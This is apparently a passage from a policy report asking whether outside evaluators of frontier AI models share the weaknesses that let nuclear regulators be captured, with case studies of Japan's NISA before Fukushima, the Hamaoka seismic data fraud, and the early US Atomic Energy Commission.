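# Do frontier AI evaluators share the weaknesses that let nuclear regulators be captured?

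## What regulatory capture is and the six conditions to look for

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. Scholars first developed the idea by studying railroads, trucking and airlines, and it is now a common explanation for disasters in regulated industries. Inquiries into the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Fukushima (2011) found that regulators had grown too close to the operators whose plants they approved.

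People now have a similar worry about the testing of frontier AI models, the most capable ones. In this report, developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators are the outside bodies, public or private, that test the models or review the developers' safety claims.

### Approval regimes and evaluators

Nuclear power runs under an approval regime, in which an operator may go ahead with a project only after the regulator accepts its license application or safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe). Refusal stops the project and delay costs money, so the operator has a strong reason to win over the officials who decide.

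Most AI evaluators have no such power. They attack a model to find its weaknesses, measure its abilities on benchmarks, or test it for a particular danger, such as helping with cyberattacks, and then report their findings. The developer decides whether to release the model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026 without a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions on their release. Those powers would come close to an approval regime.

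Because an evaluator has no power to approve, its value depends on its independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators use their own judgment on methods and interpretation, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. The paper adds that, in practice, the evaluator must also be able to run and repeat its tests and keep operating over time. On this view, an evaluator can lose its independence before anyone changes its conclusions.

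### From Stigler to cultural capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971 by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Industries want to use the state's unique power to coerce to get subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitute products, and price-fixing. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. Voters would reject many such favors if asked directly, but asking them about every issue is impractical, so representatives with wide discretion decide instead. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*,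 though the idea has been associated with him ever since.

Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects: whoever gained must have been the intended winner. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that shortcut. Under their definition, capture occurs when regulation is consistently or repeatedly turned from the public interest toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself." An industry may do well out of a rule through coincidence, error or sound policy. To establish capture, an investigator has to

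- give an account of the public interest specific enough for others to prove it wrong,
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. In the same volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

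The hard part of this test is defining the public interest. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one workable benchmark is the intent of the statutes a regulator administers. Many AI evaluators have no statute to administer, so the nearest substitutes are their stated purpose and published testing standards.

Intent is also hard to find where nobody bribes or threatens anyone. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) examines the American agencies that relaxed banking rules before the 2007–2009 crash. Many officials seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets served the public. Kwak's explanation is cultural capture, in which an industry gains influence because regulators lean toward the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially.

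Kwak supports each of these with studies from outside regulation. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. Players in a bargaining game offered more money to people the experimenters had labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the label was effectively random. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who could watch them from behind, but only if their shifts overlapped enough. Kwak concedes that in most real cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

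One of his anecdotes has a close parallel in AI. In 2010, officials from a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he mistook for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Large banks typically have examiners from their main regulator stationed on site. AI now has a similar arrangement called embedded assessment, in which outsiders evaluate a developer from within, with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to such arrangements in September 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Embedding lets evaluators see more, but it also puts them in daily contact with the people they assess.

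### Channels of influence in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study of capture in AI. It defines capture as a policy outcome that both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels and asked which mattered most.

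| Channel | What the industry does | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frames the problem; promotes its own metrics and default rules | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies and meets policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funds or promotes researchers who influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds or selectively shares information | 9 |
| Status | Benefits from deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
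| Media capture | Influences journalists and outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money, favors or prestige | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stalls a body's work | 1 |
| Information overload | Floods officials with material | 1 |
| Private threats | Threatens lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |
| Revolving door, group identity, relationship networks, capture of private regulators, public relations | Various | 3 to 6 each |

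Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time. Their worries were mainly about rules that would be too weak or absent, and only three discussed Stigler's scenario of companies using regulation against competitors. These counts come from a small, non-random sample and concern pressure on lawmakers and officials in early 2024, so we can't use them to rank the dangers facing evaluators today. But Wei and colleagues extend the argument to private auditors and model evaluators. One interviewee noted that auditors speak at the same events as the industry and thought that some indirect influence was "certainly" happening.

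### The six conditions

Six conditions recur in this literature, and both nuclear regulators and AI evaluators can be checked for them: dependence on the industry for access and data, staff who come from the industry and return to it, less expertise than the industry has, placement within a body that promotes the industry, reliance on voluntary cooperation, and a worldview shared with the industry.

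**Dependence for access and data.** *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outside evaluators need a developer's permission as well as its model. Model access may mean queries only (black-box access), the model's internal weights and activations (white-box access), or training records, staff and documents as well. Whoever grants access can limit what an evaluator discovers and affect what it is willing to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that future access depends on cooperative relations, so assessors may feel pressure to avoid damaging findings. Several of the paper's contributors work at evaluators, which makes this observation somewhat more credible. Written terms help because, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), clear access rights make a developer less likely to restrict a review once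 it is underway or block follow-up on a worrying result.

**Staff drawn from and returning to industry.** A familiar concern is that officials go easy on future employers. Kwak adds that movement between regulators and industry also affects officials who never plan to leave, because the industry representatives they deal with are former coworkers and friends. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared AI with the nuclear industry of the 1950s, when few credible specialists worked outside it. An evaluator that refused to hire from developers would struggle to find people who understand the models, so avoiding the next condition partly requires accepting this one.

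**Less expertise than the industry.** *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that officials who know they lack expertise ask those who have it, and in AI those people mostly work for the large companies. A regulator that cannot check a technical claim relies on how much it trusts the person making it. Kwak gives the example of the statistical models that banks used to calculate how much capital they needed. Regulators might not have understood the mathematics, but famous economists vouched for it.

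**The evaluator is part of a body that promotes the industry.** An agency that must both promote an industry and keep it safe may end up doing only one, which Wei and colleagues list as a possible form of capture. A harsh safety finding embarrasses the evaluator's superiors, who control its budget and appointments. A private evaluator is in a similar position if its parent company or main backer has a stake in the developers' success.

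**Voluntary cooperation.** A nuclear operator may be the only source of data about its plant, but the law can still require it to hand the data over. An AI developer under no such duty can refuse or choose another evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports that external evaluations typically happen when companies opt in or when they commission and pay for the work. In both cases, the company controls the terms. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from choosing auditors likely to favor them.

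**A shared worldview.** This is cultural capture in the strict sense. The evaluator and developer share assumptions about which risks matter and how much testing is enough, and the evaluator stops asking questions that an outsider would ask. Convictions shared among a regulator's staff can also protect it from capture. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often joined because they wanted to protect the environment. Many people go into AI evaluation because they worry about AI, which may make them harder to win over or may make them trust a developer whose leaders say they share that worry.

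Each condition can be graded as present, partly present or absent in a given body. This scale is adapted from Adan and colleagues, who code control over an evaluation's resources as held by the evaluator, partial or external. The code depends on whether the supplier can take the resource back at will. A philanthropic grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own for as long as it runs, while free computing credits from a provider count as only partial control.

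| Condition | Present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and data | The industry decides what the body sees and can withdraw it | A contract secures access for a time, or other sources supply some of the data | Law secures access, or the body gathers the data itself |
| Staff | Key staff come from the industry and return freely | Movement runs mostly one way, or waiting periods slow it | Staff make careers elsewhere and rules bar quick moves |
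| Expertise | The body relies on the industry's tests and explanations | It can check some subjects but not others | It designs its own tests and finds what the industry missed |
| Home | Its parent body has a duty or a stake in promoting the industry | It is a separate unit, but a promoter sets its budget or picks its head | No promoter controls its money, staff or publications |
| Cooperation | The company can refuse without legal penalty | Law requires an evaluation, but the company chooses who does it | Law compels cooperation with a body the company did not choose |
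| Worldview | Records or testimony show the body treating industry assumptions as settled | Close ties exist alongside open disagreement on substance | The body's staff, backers and public positions are distinct from the industry's |

The worldview row is the weakest, since it relies on what people happened to write down or admit to an inquiry.

### Exposure and captured conduct

A body that meets one or more of the six conditions is exposed to capture, but that doesn't prove captured conduct, which means acts that favor the industry over the public, such as softening a finding, waiving a requirement or suppressing a report. Carpenter and Moss illustrate this distinction with a murder case in which neighbors hear a father and son quarrel bitterly, and days later someone kills the father. The quarrel is a good reason to investigate the son, but it isn't enough to convict him.

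Bodies exposed to capture do sometimes act against an industry's convenience. The UK institute depends on agreements with the companies for its access. But CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. This is good evidence of the institute's competence but weaker evidence of its independence, because OpenAI also gained from learning of the flaws before its customers did. A finding that the developer wanted to keep quiet would be a better test of independence.

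The inference also fails in the other direction. A mild report may mean that the model was safe, or that the evaluators had too little time or information to find the problem. Kwak argues similarly that outcomes at the banking agencies depend partly on luck, so a bad outcome does not prove that the policy was bad when officials chose it. Even proof that a regulator favored industry does not show which condition caused it, or whether the cause was an ordinary bribe. Evidence of captured conduct has to come from what the evaluators did, such as changing a draft after the developer read it, with no new facts to justify the change.

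### Can a body without power be captured?

A serious objection to applying any of this to AI evaluators comes from Stigler's theory, in which industries pursue regulators because regulators can coerce. An evaluator that cannot block a release, exclude a rival or impose a fine has no such power for a developer to use. A developer that dislikes the evaluator's findings can ignore them or stop inviting it, and either is easier than winning it over.

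But a favorable report is still valuable to a company. Brundage and colleagues describe how users, investors, insurers and policymakers all want some assurance beyond the company's word, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives external evaluation legal value. Reports from a body without approval power can also be influential. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that security experts widely cited the UK institute's findings on Anthropic's first Mythos model. Oversight may even be useful to an industry because it is weak. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, since it "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision while supervising almost nothing. The letter shows why a company might prefer a weak overseer to none,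 though Carpenter and Moss caution that it shows only what one interested observer expected and does not prove that the commission acted that way.

So even if the objection is right, the danger mostly takes a different form rather than disappearing. A developer has little need to win over an evaluator it can drop, but an evaluator that fears being dropped may censor itself.

A small calculation, made up here for illustration and not taken from any source, shows how large that pressure could be. Suppose an evaluator values each future round of access at *V*, and discounts each round by a factor *d* for every step it lies in the future. All future rounds together are then worth *dV* + *d*²*V* + *d*³*V* and so on, which adds up to *dV*/(1 − *d*). If a harsh report carries a probability *q* of losing access for good, the expected cost of publishing it is

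*qdV*/(1 − *d*).

With *V* = 1, *d* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.25, future access is worth 4 and the expected loss from publishing is 1, the value of one round of access. If the evaluator cares more about the future, with *d* = 0.9, the expected loss rises to 2.25. The developer doesn't have to threaten anything, because *q* is only the evaluator's belief about how likely publishing is to end its access. Where the law guarantees access, *q* is 0 and so is the expected loss.

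The formula leaves out incentives that work against capture. An evaluator caught softening a report loses the credibility that made its reports useful, and a developer that cuts off a critic may damage its own reputation. The formula also covers only the fear of losing access. A legal guarantee of access would not address the bias of an evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer or already sees the risks as the developer does.

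## Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the power grid, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could no longer cool the reactors. Three of them melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave the area. The agency responsible for the plant's safety, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

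*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) is the fullest account of how NISA behaved. The Diet, Japan's parliament, created the commission by law and gave it the means to obtain documents. Its ten members and their staff heard from 1,167 people. The commission concluded that the accident was "manmade" and that relations between NISA and the power companies were "a typical example" of regulatory capture.

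### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Japan's government and businesses embraced nuclear power to secure the country's energy supply, and the same bureaucracy promoted and regulated it. The United States separated those two jobs in 1975. Japan created NISA when it reorganized its ministries in January 2001, but put the new agency inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which went on promoting nuclear power.

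The Diet commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, later argued that this decision left NISA without autonomy from the start. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) describes a similar origin for the Nuclear Safety Commission, the advisory body that wrote Japan's nuclear safety guidelines. It began within the Science and Technology Agency, which the government had founded in the 1950s partly to promote the nuclear industry. Of the six conditions for capture, the easiest to establish here is therefore that the regulator was part of a body that promoted the industry.

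The arrangement also blurred responsibility. *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) compares the four main Japanese inquiries into the accident. One of them, a private inquiry organized by former newspaper editor Yoichi Funabashi, found that two ministries promoted nuclear power while also influencing its safety rules, and that NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission had no clear division of labor.

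### Expertise, staff and data

The Diet commission named the regulators' lack of expertise as a direct cause of their capture. According to Lukner and Sakaki, the private inquiry found that the power companies had far more money and technical knowledge than the agencies, and that the civil service preferred generalists to specialists, so officials struggled to build up expertise of their own.

This affected the standard for tsunami safety. NISA used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to estimate how high a tsunami might reach. The Diet commission found that the society had adopted the method through an unclear process in which the power companies were improperly involved. NISA accepted the method without checking whether it was valid.

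Many Japanese officials retire into jobs in the industries they used to oversee, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven." In May 2011 METI counted 68 former officials who had become executives or advisers at 12 power companies over the previous 50 years. One of the latest was Toru Ishida, a former head of METI's energy agency, who became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011 and resigned that April after public criticism. The count covers the whole ministry, not just its safety staff, and averages little more than one person a year. It shows that officials could hope for such jobs, but not that any of them traded a safety decision for one. Since most of the movement was from the ministry to industry, this condition was partly present.

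NISA also depended on the companies for evidence about their own plants, as a scandal in 2002 made clear. In 2000, Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, told the Japanese government that TEPCO was hiding cracks in a steam dryer, which removes moisture from the steam before it reaches the turbine. Officials revealed his identity to TEPCO and asked the company to investigate itself, and the reactors kept running in the meantime.

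In August 2002 NISA finally announced that TEPCO might have falsified inspection records in 29 cases at its three nuclear plants. Some of the records concerned cracks in core shrouds, the steel cylinders that surround a reactor's fuel. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

Officials had to approach TEPCO about Sugaoka's accusations sooner or later because it held the records, which explains part of their conduct. But they could have sent inspectors to the plant without naming him. Giving TEPCO his name protected the company at his expense and warned other potential informants that they could be named too. The disclosure is therefore evidence of captured conduct as well as vulnerability to capture.

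### Voluntary measures and the belief in safety

Japan required companies to have a license to operate a reactor but left it to them to prepare for severe accidents, which are worse than a plant is designed to handle. In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that operators should plan these preparations using their own "technical competency" and "expertise," without detailed regulation.

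When residents sued to overturn reactor licenses, the government had told the courts that the existing rules already made the plants safe. Some officials feared that compulsory measures against severe accidents would contradict this by implying that the rules were inadequate and the plants defective, a problem that voluntary measures avoided.

According to the Diet commission, the companies planned for internal problems such as operator error, but not for earthquakes or tsunamis. Some equipment meant for severe accidents was less robust than the equipment for normal operation.

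The regulators and companies also shared what the private inquiry called the "safety myth," the belief that a serious nuclear accident could not happen in Japan. In Lukner and Sakaki's account, people who held this belief dismissed Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as irrelevant because they thought Japan had better technology. The authorities avoided evacuation drills because drills might worry people. TEPCO's list of nuclear risks included losing public trust and running its reactors less often, but not a severe accident.

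This differs somewhat from the cultural capture that Kwak found among American bank regulators, who tended to admire or identify with bankers. Japanese officials had publicly promised that the plants were safe, so they had their own reputations to protect. Even an official who disliked TEPCO would have had good reason to avoid a finding that the plants were unsafe.

The power companies reinforced this through their lobby, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. When the regulators began to favor binding rules on severe accidents in 2010, the federation lobbied hard to delay them. The Diet commission found that the companies opposed the rules because they wanted to avoid lawsuits and feared having to modify existing reactors. It also found that TEPCO responded to tsunami warnings by lobbying and putting forward alternative scientific studies.

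The commission's full report made a similar charge about radiation, accusing the companies of trying to steer research toward smaller estimates of harm and expert opinion toward looser protection. In *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?*, Ikeda, the president of a Japanese think tank, rejects this. He wrote that he knew of no researcher who had presented flawed views because of such steering, and that most radiation biologists thought the international recommendations too strict. Even if he is right, the companies may still have tried to influence the research and expert opinion.

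### How regulators avoided a rule on long blackouts

A station blackout occurs when a nuclear plant loses all alternating-current power, both from the grid and from its own generators. Batteries and steam-driven pumps can keep a reactor cool for a while. A regulator has to decide how long a plant must be able to withstand a blackout.

Japan's answer was very lenient. Guideline 27 of the Nuclear Safety Commission's design rules stated that designers did not need to consider a long blackout, as the commission's own review of its design guidelines (2012) acknowledged after the accident. The weak requirement survived in four steps:

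1. Other countries introduced stricter rules, and Japanese regulators discussed whether to revise theirs. American guidance called for plants to cope with a blackout lasting several hours.
2. The regulators told the operators that they didn't need to consider a blackout, because one was unlikely and other safeguards were in place.
3. The regulators then asked the operators to write a report explaining why this was reasonable. The Diet commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this request.
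4. The guideline stayed as it was. TEPCO's emergency manual had no instructions for a prolonged blackout, according to Kurokawa and Ninomiya.

A later opportunity also led to no change. After a blackout at a Taiwanese nuclear plant in 2001, the Nuclear Safety Commission discussed whether the same thing could happen in Japan. A NISA official replied that Japan's boiling-water reactors could last at least eight hours without power and that power cuts on the Japanese grid usually lasted about 30 minutes, and the discussion ended there. That answer depended on the grid being easy to repair after whatever cut the power.

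The request in step 3 is the most damaging evidence against the regulators. They had noticed the problem, but they let the companies that would have had to pay for a stricter rule write the case against it. This was convenient because the regulators lacked expertise, and their earlier assurances gave them a reason to want the answer they got.

This example meets Carpenter and Moss's test of industry intent less clearly, because the regulators asked for the industry's help. The federation's lobbying against severe-accident rules in 2010 is better evidence of intent.

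A somewhat stricter rule might not have saved the plant. The Diet commission's timeline shows that steam-driven cooling ran for about 35 hours after the tsunami at Unit 3 and for nearly 70 hours at Unit 2. Both reactors melted down even though their cooling ran longer than the eight hours NISA had talked about.

After the September 11 attacks, a US security order told nuclear plants to prepare for the damage a terrorist attack could do. NISA knew about the American measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO. The commission believed the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done so and TEPCO had put them in place.

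### How NISA let TEPCO postpone its earthquake and tsunami defenses

In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guide to earthquake safety. NISA told every operator to check its existing reactors against the new version, including for tsunami risk. But Japan had no legal system for "backfitting," or applying new requirements to old plants. NISA could ask for a study, but it left TEPCO to decide whether to carry out the reinforcement the study called for.

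In March 2008, TEPCO submitted an interim report on Unit 5 that assumed shaking of up to 600 gal (1 gal is one centimeter per second squared), compared with 265 gal in the plant's original design. NISA accepted the report in 2009, although it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other important installations.

The full results were due in June 2009, but TEPCO decided internally to move the deadline to January 2016. The Diet commission found that NISA knew reinforcement was necessary and the work was late, but did not make the company hurry. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had not reinforced Units 1 to 3 at all.

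Something similar happened with the tsunami defenses, though much of the evidence emerged only in court cases years later. In *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama reconstructs the events from testimony and prosecutors' records. In July 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that a tsunami-generating earthquake of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. The civil engineers' method, published that February, had assumed that no major tsunami-generating earthquake would happen there.

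TEPCO's own tsunami specialists thought the new safety check required them to take the government's assessment into account. In spring 2008 a contractor calculated for them a wave of up to 15.7 meters. The plant stood 10 meters above the sea. The specialists began to study seawalls and breakwaters.

On July 31, 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the question. The plant would keep its old tsunami assumption until the society had finished. Makoto Takao, who managed the specialists, testified that he "lost heart." Another manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time." In 2009 the specialists proposed forming a team from several departments to work on countermeasures, but TEPCO turned that down too.

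TEPCO reported the 15.7-meter figure to NISA only on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster, so NISA can't be blamed for ignoring it before then. But NISA already knew enough to act without it. The government's assessment was public, and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power.

NISA had also adopted the society's method without examining it, so TEPCO could delay by sending an awkward result back to the society and still appear to be following proper scientific procedure. An agency with its own tsunami experts could have compared the two assessments itself, and one with backfitting powers could have ordered TEPCO to build defenses while the research continued.

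It is disputed whether such an order would have prevented the accident. The Diet commission thought the accident was preventable. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees, because the real tsunami was so much larger than the predicted one that defenses based on the prediction would probably have failed. One of the four judges dissented. The ruling leaves open whether NISA was captured, since a regulator can be wrongly lenient with a company even when strictness would have made no difference.

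### Where the four inquiries disagreed

Lukner and Sakaki found that the inquiries mostly agreed about what had gone wrong, except that TEPCO defended itself on several points. The inquiries differed more over why the regulators had failed.

| Inquiry | Evidence and powers | Explanation of the regulators' failure |
|---|---|---|
| Government committee, appointed by the prime minister | Almost 800 interviews; private hearings; no power to compel cooperation | Too little staff, technical knowledge and authority |
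| Diet commission, created by parliament | Almost 1,200 interviews; mostly public hearings; legal means to obtain documents | Collusion with the power companies |
| Private inquiry, run by a new think tank | More than 300 interviews; TEPCO's top executives refused to take part | The safety myth, unclear duties and far fewer resources than the companies |
| TEPCO's internal inquiry | About 600 employees interviewed | NISA had failed to pass on the American security measures |

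The government committee criticized TEPCO harshly but the state much more gently. It called the government's emergency preparations "reasonable to a certain extent," given how administration worked. It mentioned the safety myth without explaining its origins, and it did not discuss the close ties between agencies and power companies. Yet it recommended a regulator separate from those who promote nuclear power, which suggests that its members saw the problem.

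The committee's explanation is worth taking seriously, because an overwhelmed regulator can make the same bad decisions as a captured one. If NISA was merely overwhelmed, more staff and money might have been enough to fix it. But a lack of capacity doesn't easily explain why NISA decided the answer on blackouts first and then asked the industry for reasons. An agency unable to study the issue might instead have overlooked it or asked outside experts for help. The Diet commission needed its legal powers to obtain this evidence, and the committee had no power to compel cooperation, so they may have reached different conclusions partly because they had access to different evidence.

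Party politics doesn't explain the Diet commission's severity either. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed while all of Japan's reactors were built, pushed for a parliamentary inquiry because it feared that the rival party's cabinet would blame it for the disaster. Yet the Diet commission criticized the system the LDP had built more harshly than the cabinet's inquiry did.

TEPCO claimed in its inquiry that nobody could have anticipated the tsunami and that its safety measures had passed government inspections. After a public outcry, the company withdrew many of these arguments in late 2012 and early 2013. The defense still illustrates a danger of weak approval, because an operator can cite the approval afterward as proof that it did enough.

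### "Made in Japan"

In his preface to the English version of the Diet report, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan." He blamed "reflexive obedience," reluctance to question authority, and insularity, among other habits. He wrote that other people in the same jobs might well have done the same.

Ikeda pointed out that the Japanese preface lacks this phrase. The preface blames capture that developed during the decades of rapid economic growth, under nearly 50 years of one-party rule, and it mentions lifetime employment and promotion by seniority. Ikeda objected that regulatory capture happens everywhere and that lobbying is much more intense in the United States. He argued that if the Japanese character were the cause, nuclear plants in other countries would be safe.

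He was right that national character explains little. The Japanese preface is more useful because it describes institutions, which other countries may or may not share. Kurokawa and Ninomiya go further, arguing that an official who expects to spend a whole career in one organization risks a great deal by dissenting from it. They also accept that culture can change and that similar groupthink can arise in many other countries. The career risk explains why it mattered so much that NISA's officials belonged to a ministry whose policy a tough safety decision could damage.

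Ikeda also complained that the accusation of capture rested on a small part of the report. He searched the full Japanese text for the word and found it in Section 5.2, where one of the examples was the dispute over radiation limits. But a word count is a poor measure of the evidence, because the blackout request, the postponed reinforcement and the lobbying over severe accidents all support the accusation, whether or not the report calls them capture. Ikeda himself agreed that the government had "certainly" become a victim of capture.

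A better criticism is that the commission used the word "capture" too strongly, to mean a state in which oversight "effectively ceases." NISA did order the safety checks after 2006, and regulators were moving toward binding severe-accident rules in 2010. Since regulation still did some good, this looks more like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture than strong capture, though weak capture can evidently still have severe consequences.

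### The 2012 reform

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the Ministry of the Environment. New safety requirements took effect in July 2013 and included backfitting, which meant the authority could now require old reactors to meet new standards.

The Diet commission had also called for a "no-return rule" without exceptions, to stop staff from moving back to the bodies that promoted nuclear power. The law that created the authority contained such a rule but allowed exceptions for the first five years. Most of the authority's first employees came from the agencies it replaced. The rule covers transfers within government, so it does not by itself stop staff from taking jobs at power companies.

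Kurokawa and Ninomiya judged the changes "cosmetic" in 2018. They complained that the Diet's lower house had called the commission's members to only one hearing and that parliament barely monitored the new authority. They also cited a 2016 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose leader said Japanese inspectors lacked the freedom to react immediately to problems. He thought they should be able to go anywhere in any plant at any time.

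Their verdict now looks too harsh. In November 2024 the authority issued its first formal refusal to let a reactor restart, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 15 had resumed operation by September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Slow approvals cost the companies money that a captured regulator would have tried to save them, though they don't prove that a regulator is independent.

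On the scale used for the six conditions, the two regulators compare as follows.

| Condition | NISA (2001–2012) | Nuclear Regulation Authority (since 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Access and data | Partly present: it had legal powers but relied on operators' records | Partly present: operators still supply the main data and analysis |
| Staff | Partly present: officials retired to power companies | Partly present: a no-return rule, but staff inherited from NISA |
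| Expertise | Present | Partly present: it challenges operators, but the 2016 review found weaknesses |
| Home | Present: inside METI | Absent: separate from METI |
| Cooperation | Partly present: licensing was compulsory, severe-accident measures voluntary | Absent: binding rules, including for old reactors |
| Worldview | Present: the safety myth | Partly present: open disagreement with operators, but old habits may persist |

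The last grade is the least certain. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), which looked back on the disaster after ten years, criticized "homework style" regulation, in which operators aim to satisfy the requirements and then believe their plant is safe once they have. Even very strict rules can encourage this attitude.

### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

The reform made the regulator much less dependent on the industry politically, but it still needed the industry's data. Chubu Electric Power, which runs the Hamaoka nuclear plant southwest of Tokyo, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. The plant lies in an area where scientists expect a huge earthquake, so the applications depended heavily on how strongly the ground might shake. On January 5, 2026, more than a decade into the review, the company disclosed "inappropriate matters" in its calculation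 of that shaking.

Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) describes how Chubu deceived the authority. The company said it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to their average as the "representative wave." In fact, employees first chose the wave they wanted, then picked 19 others that would make it look closest to the average.

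An invented example shows why this is hard to catch. Suppose hundreds of simulations produce peak shaking of between 600 and 1,400 gal, with an average of 1,000. An honest selection of 20 would usually average about 1,000. An employee who wants a lower figure can choose a wave of 800 gal, then add nine waves slightly below it and ten slightly above. The 20 waves now average about 800, and the chosen wave is the closest to that average. A regulator that checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. To detect the trick, it would need to see the simulations the company left out or run its own for comparison.

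A committee of outside lawyers investigated for the company and reported in September 2026. It found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 ground-motion assessments that looked suspicious. The falsification had begun by about 2012, World Nuclear News reported, and employees had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. Senior management dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021.

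Chubu announced that its president and chairman would resign and that it would withdraw both applications. In October it said it would book a special loss of 380 billion yen (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). It submitted an improvement plan in late November (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

Chubu's deception suggests, if anything, that the new authority had not been captured. Before 2011, power companies could often get a requirement softened or postponed by negotiating with the regulators, while Chubu's employees apparently thought they had to deceive theirs. But an independent regulator can still approve a dangerous plant if the operator chooses which results it sees. Japan had given its regulator the power to refuse an application but no reliable way to know when the data behind it were false.

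## US nuclear regulation before and after Three Mile Island

In 1974 the US Congress took the regulation of nuclear power away from the agency that promoted it, a step Japan put off until 2012. The American record since then shows how a regulator behaves when one of the six conditions for capture is gone but others remain.

### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors for the first time. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both helping this new industry grow and licensing its plants. The conflict between these two roles affected what the AEC was willing to publish. In 1964 and 1965, scientists working for the AEC updated a 1957 study of the damage a major reactor accident could do, and estimated much greater damage. The AEC shelved the update and did not release the papers until 1973.

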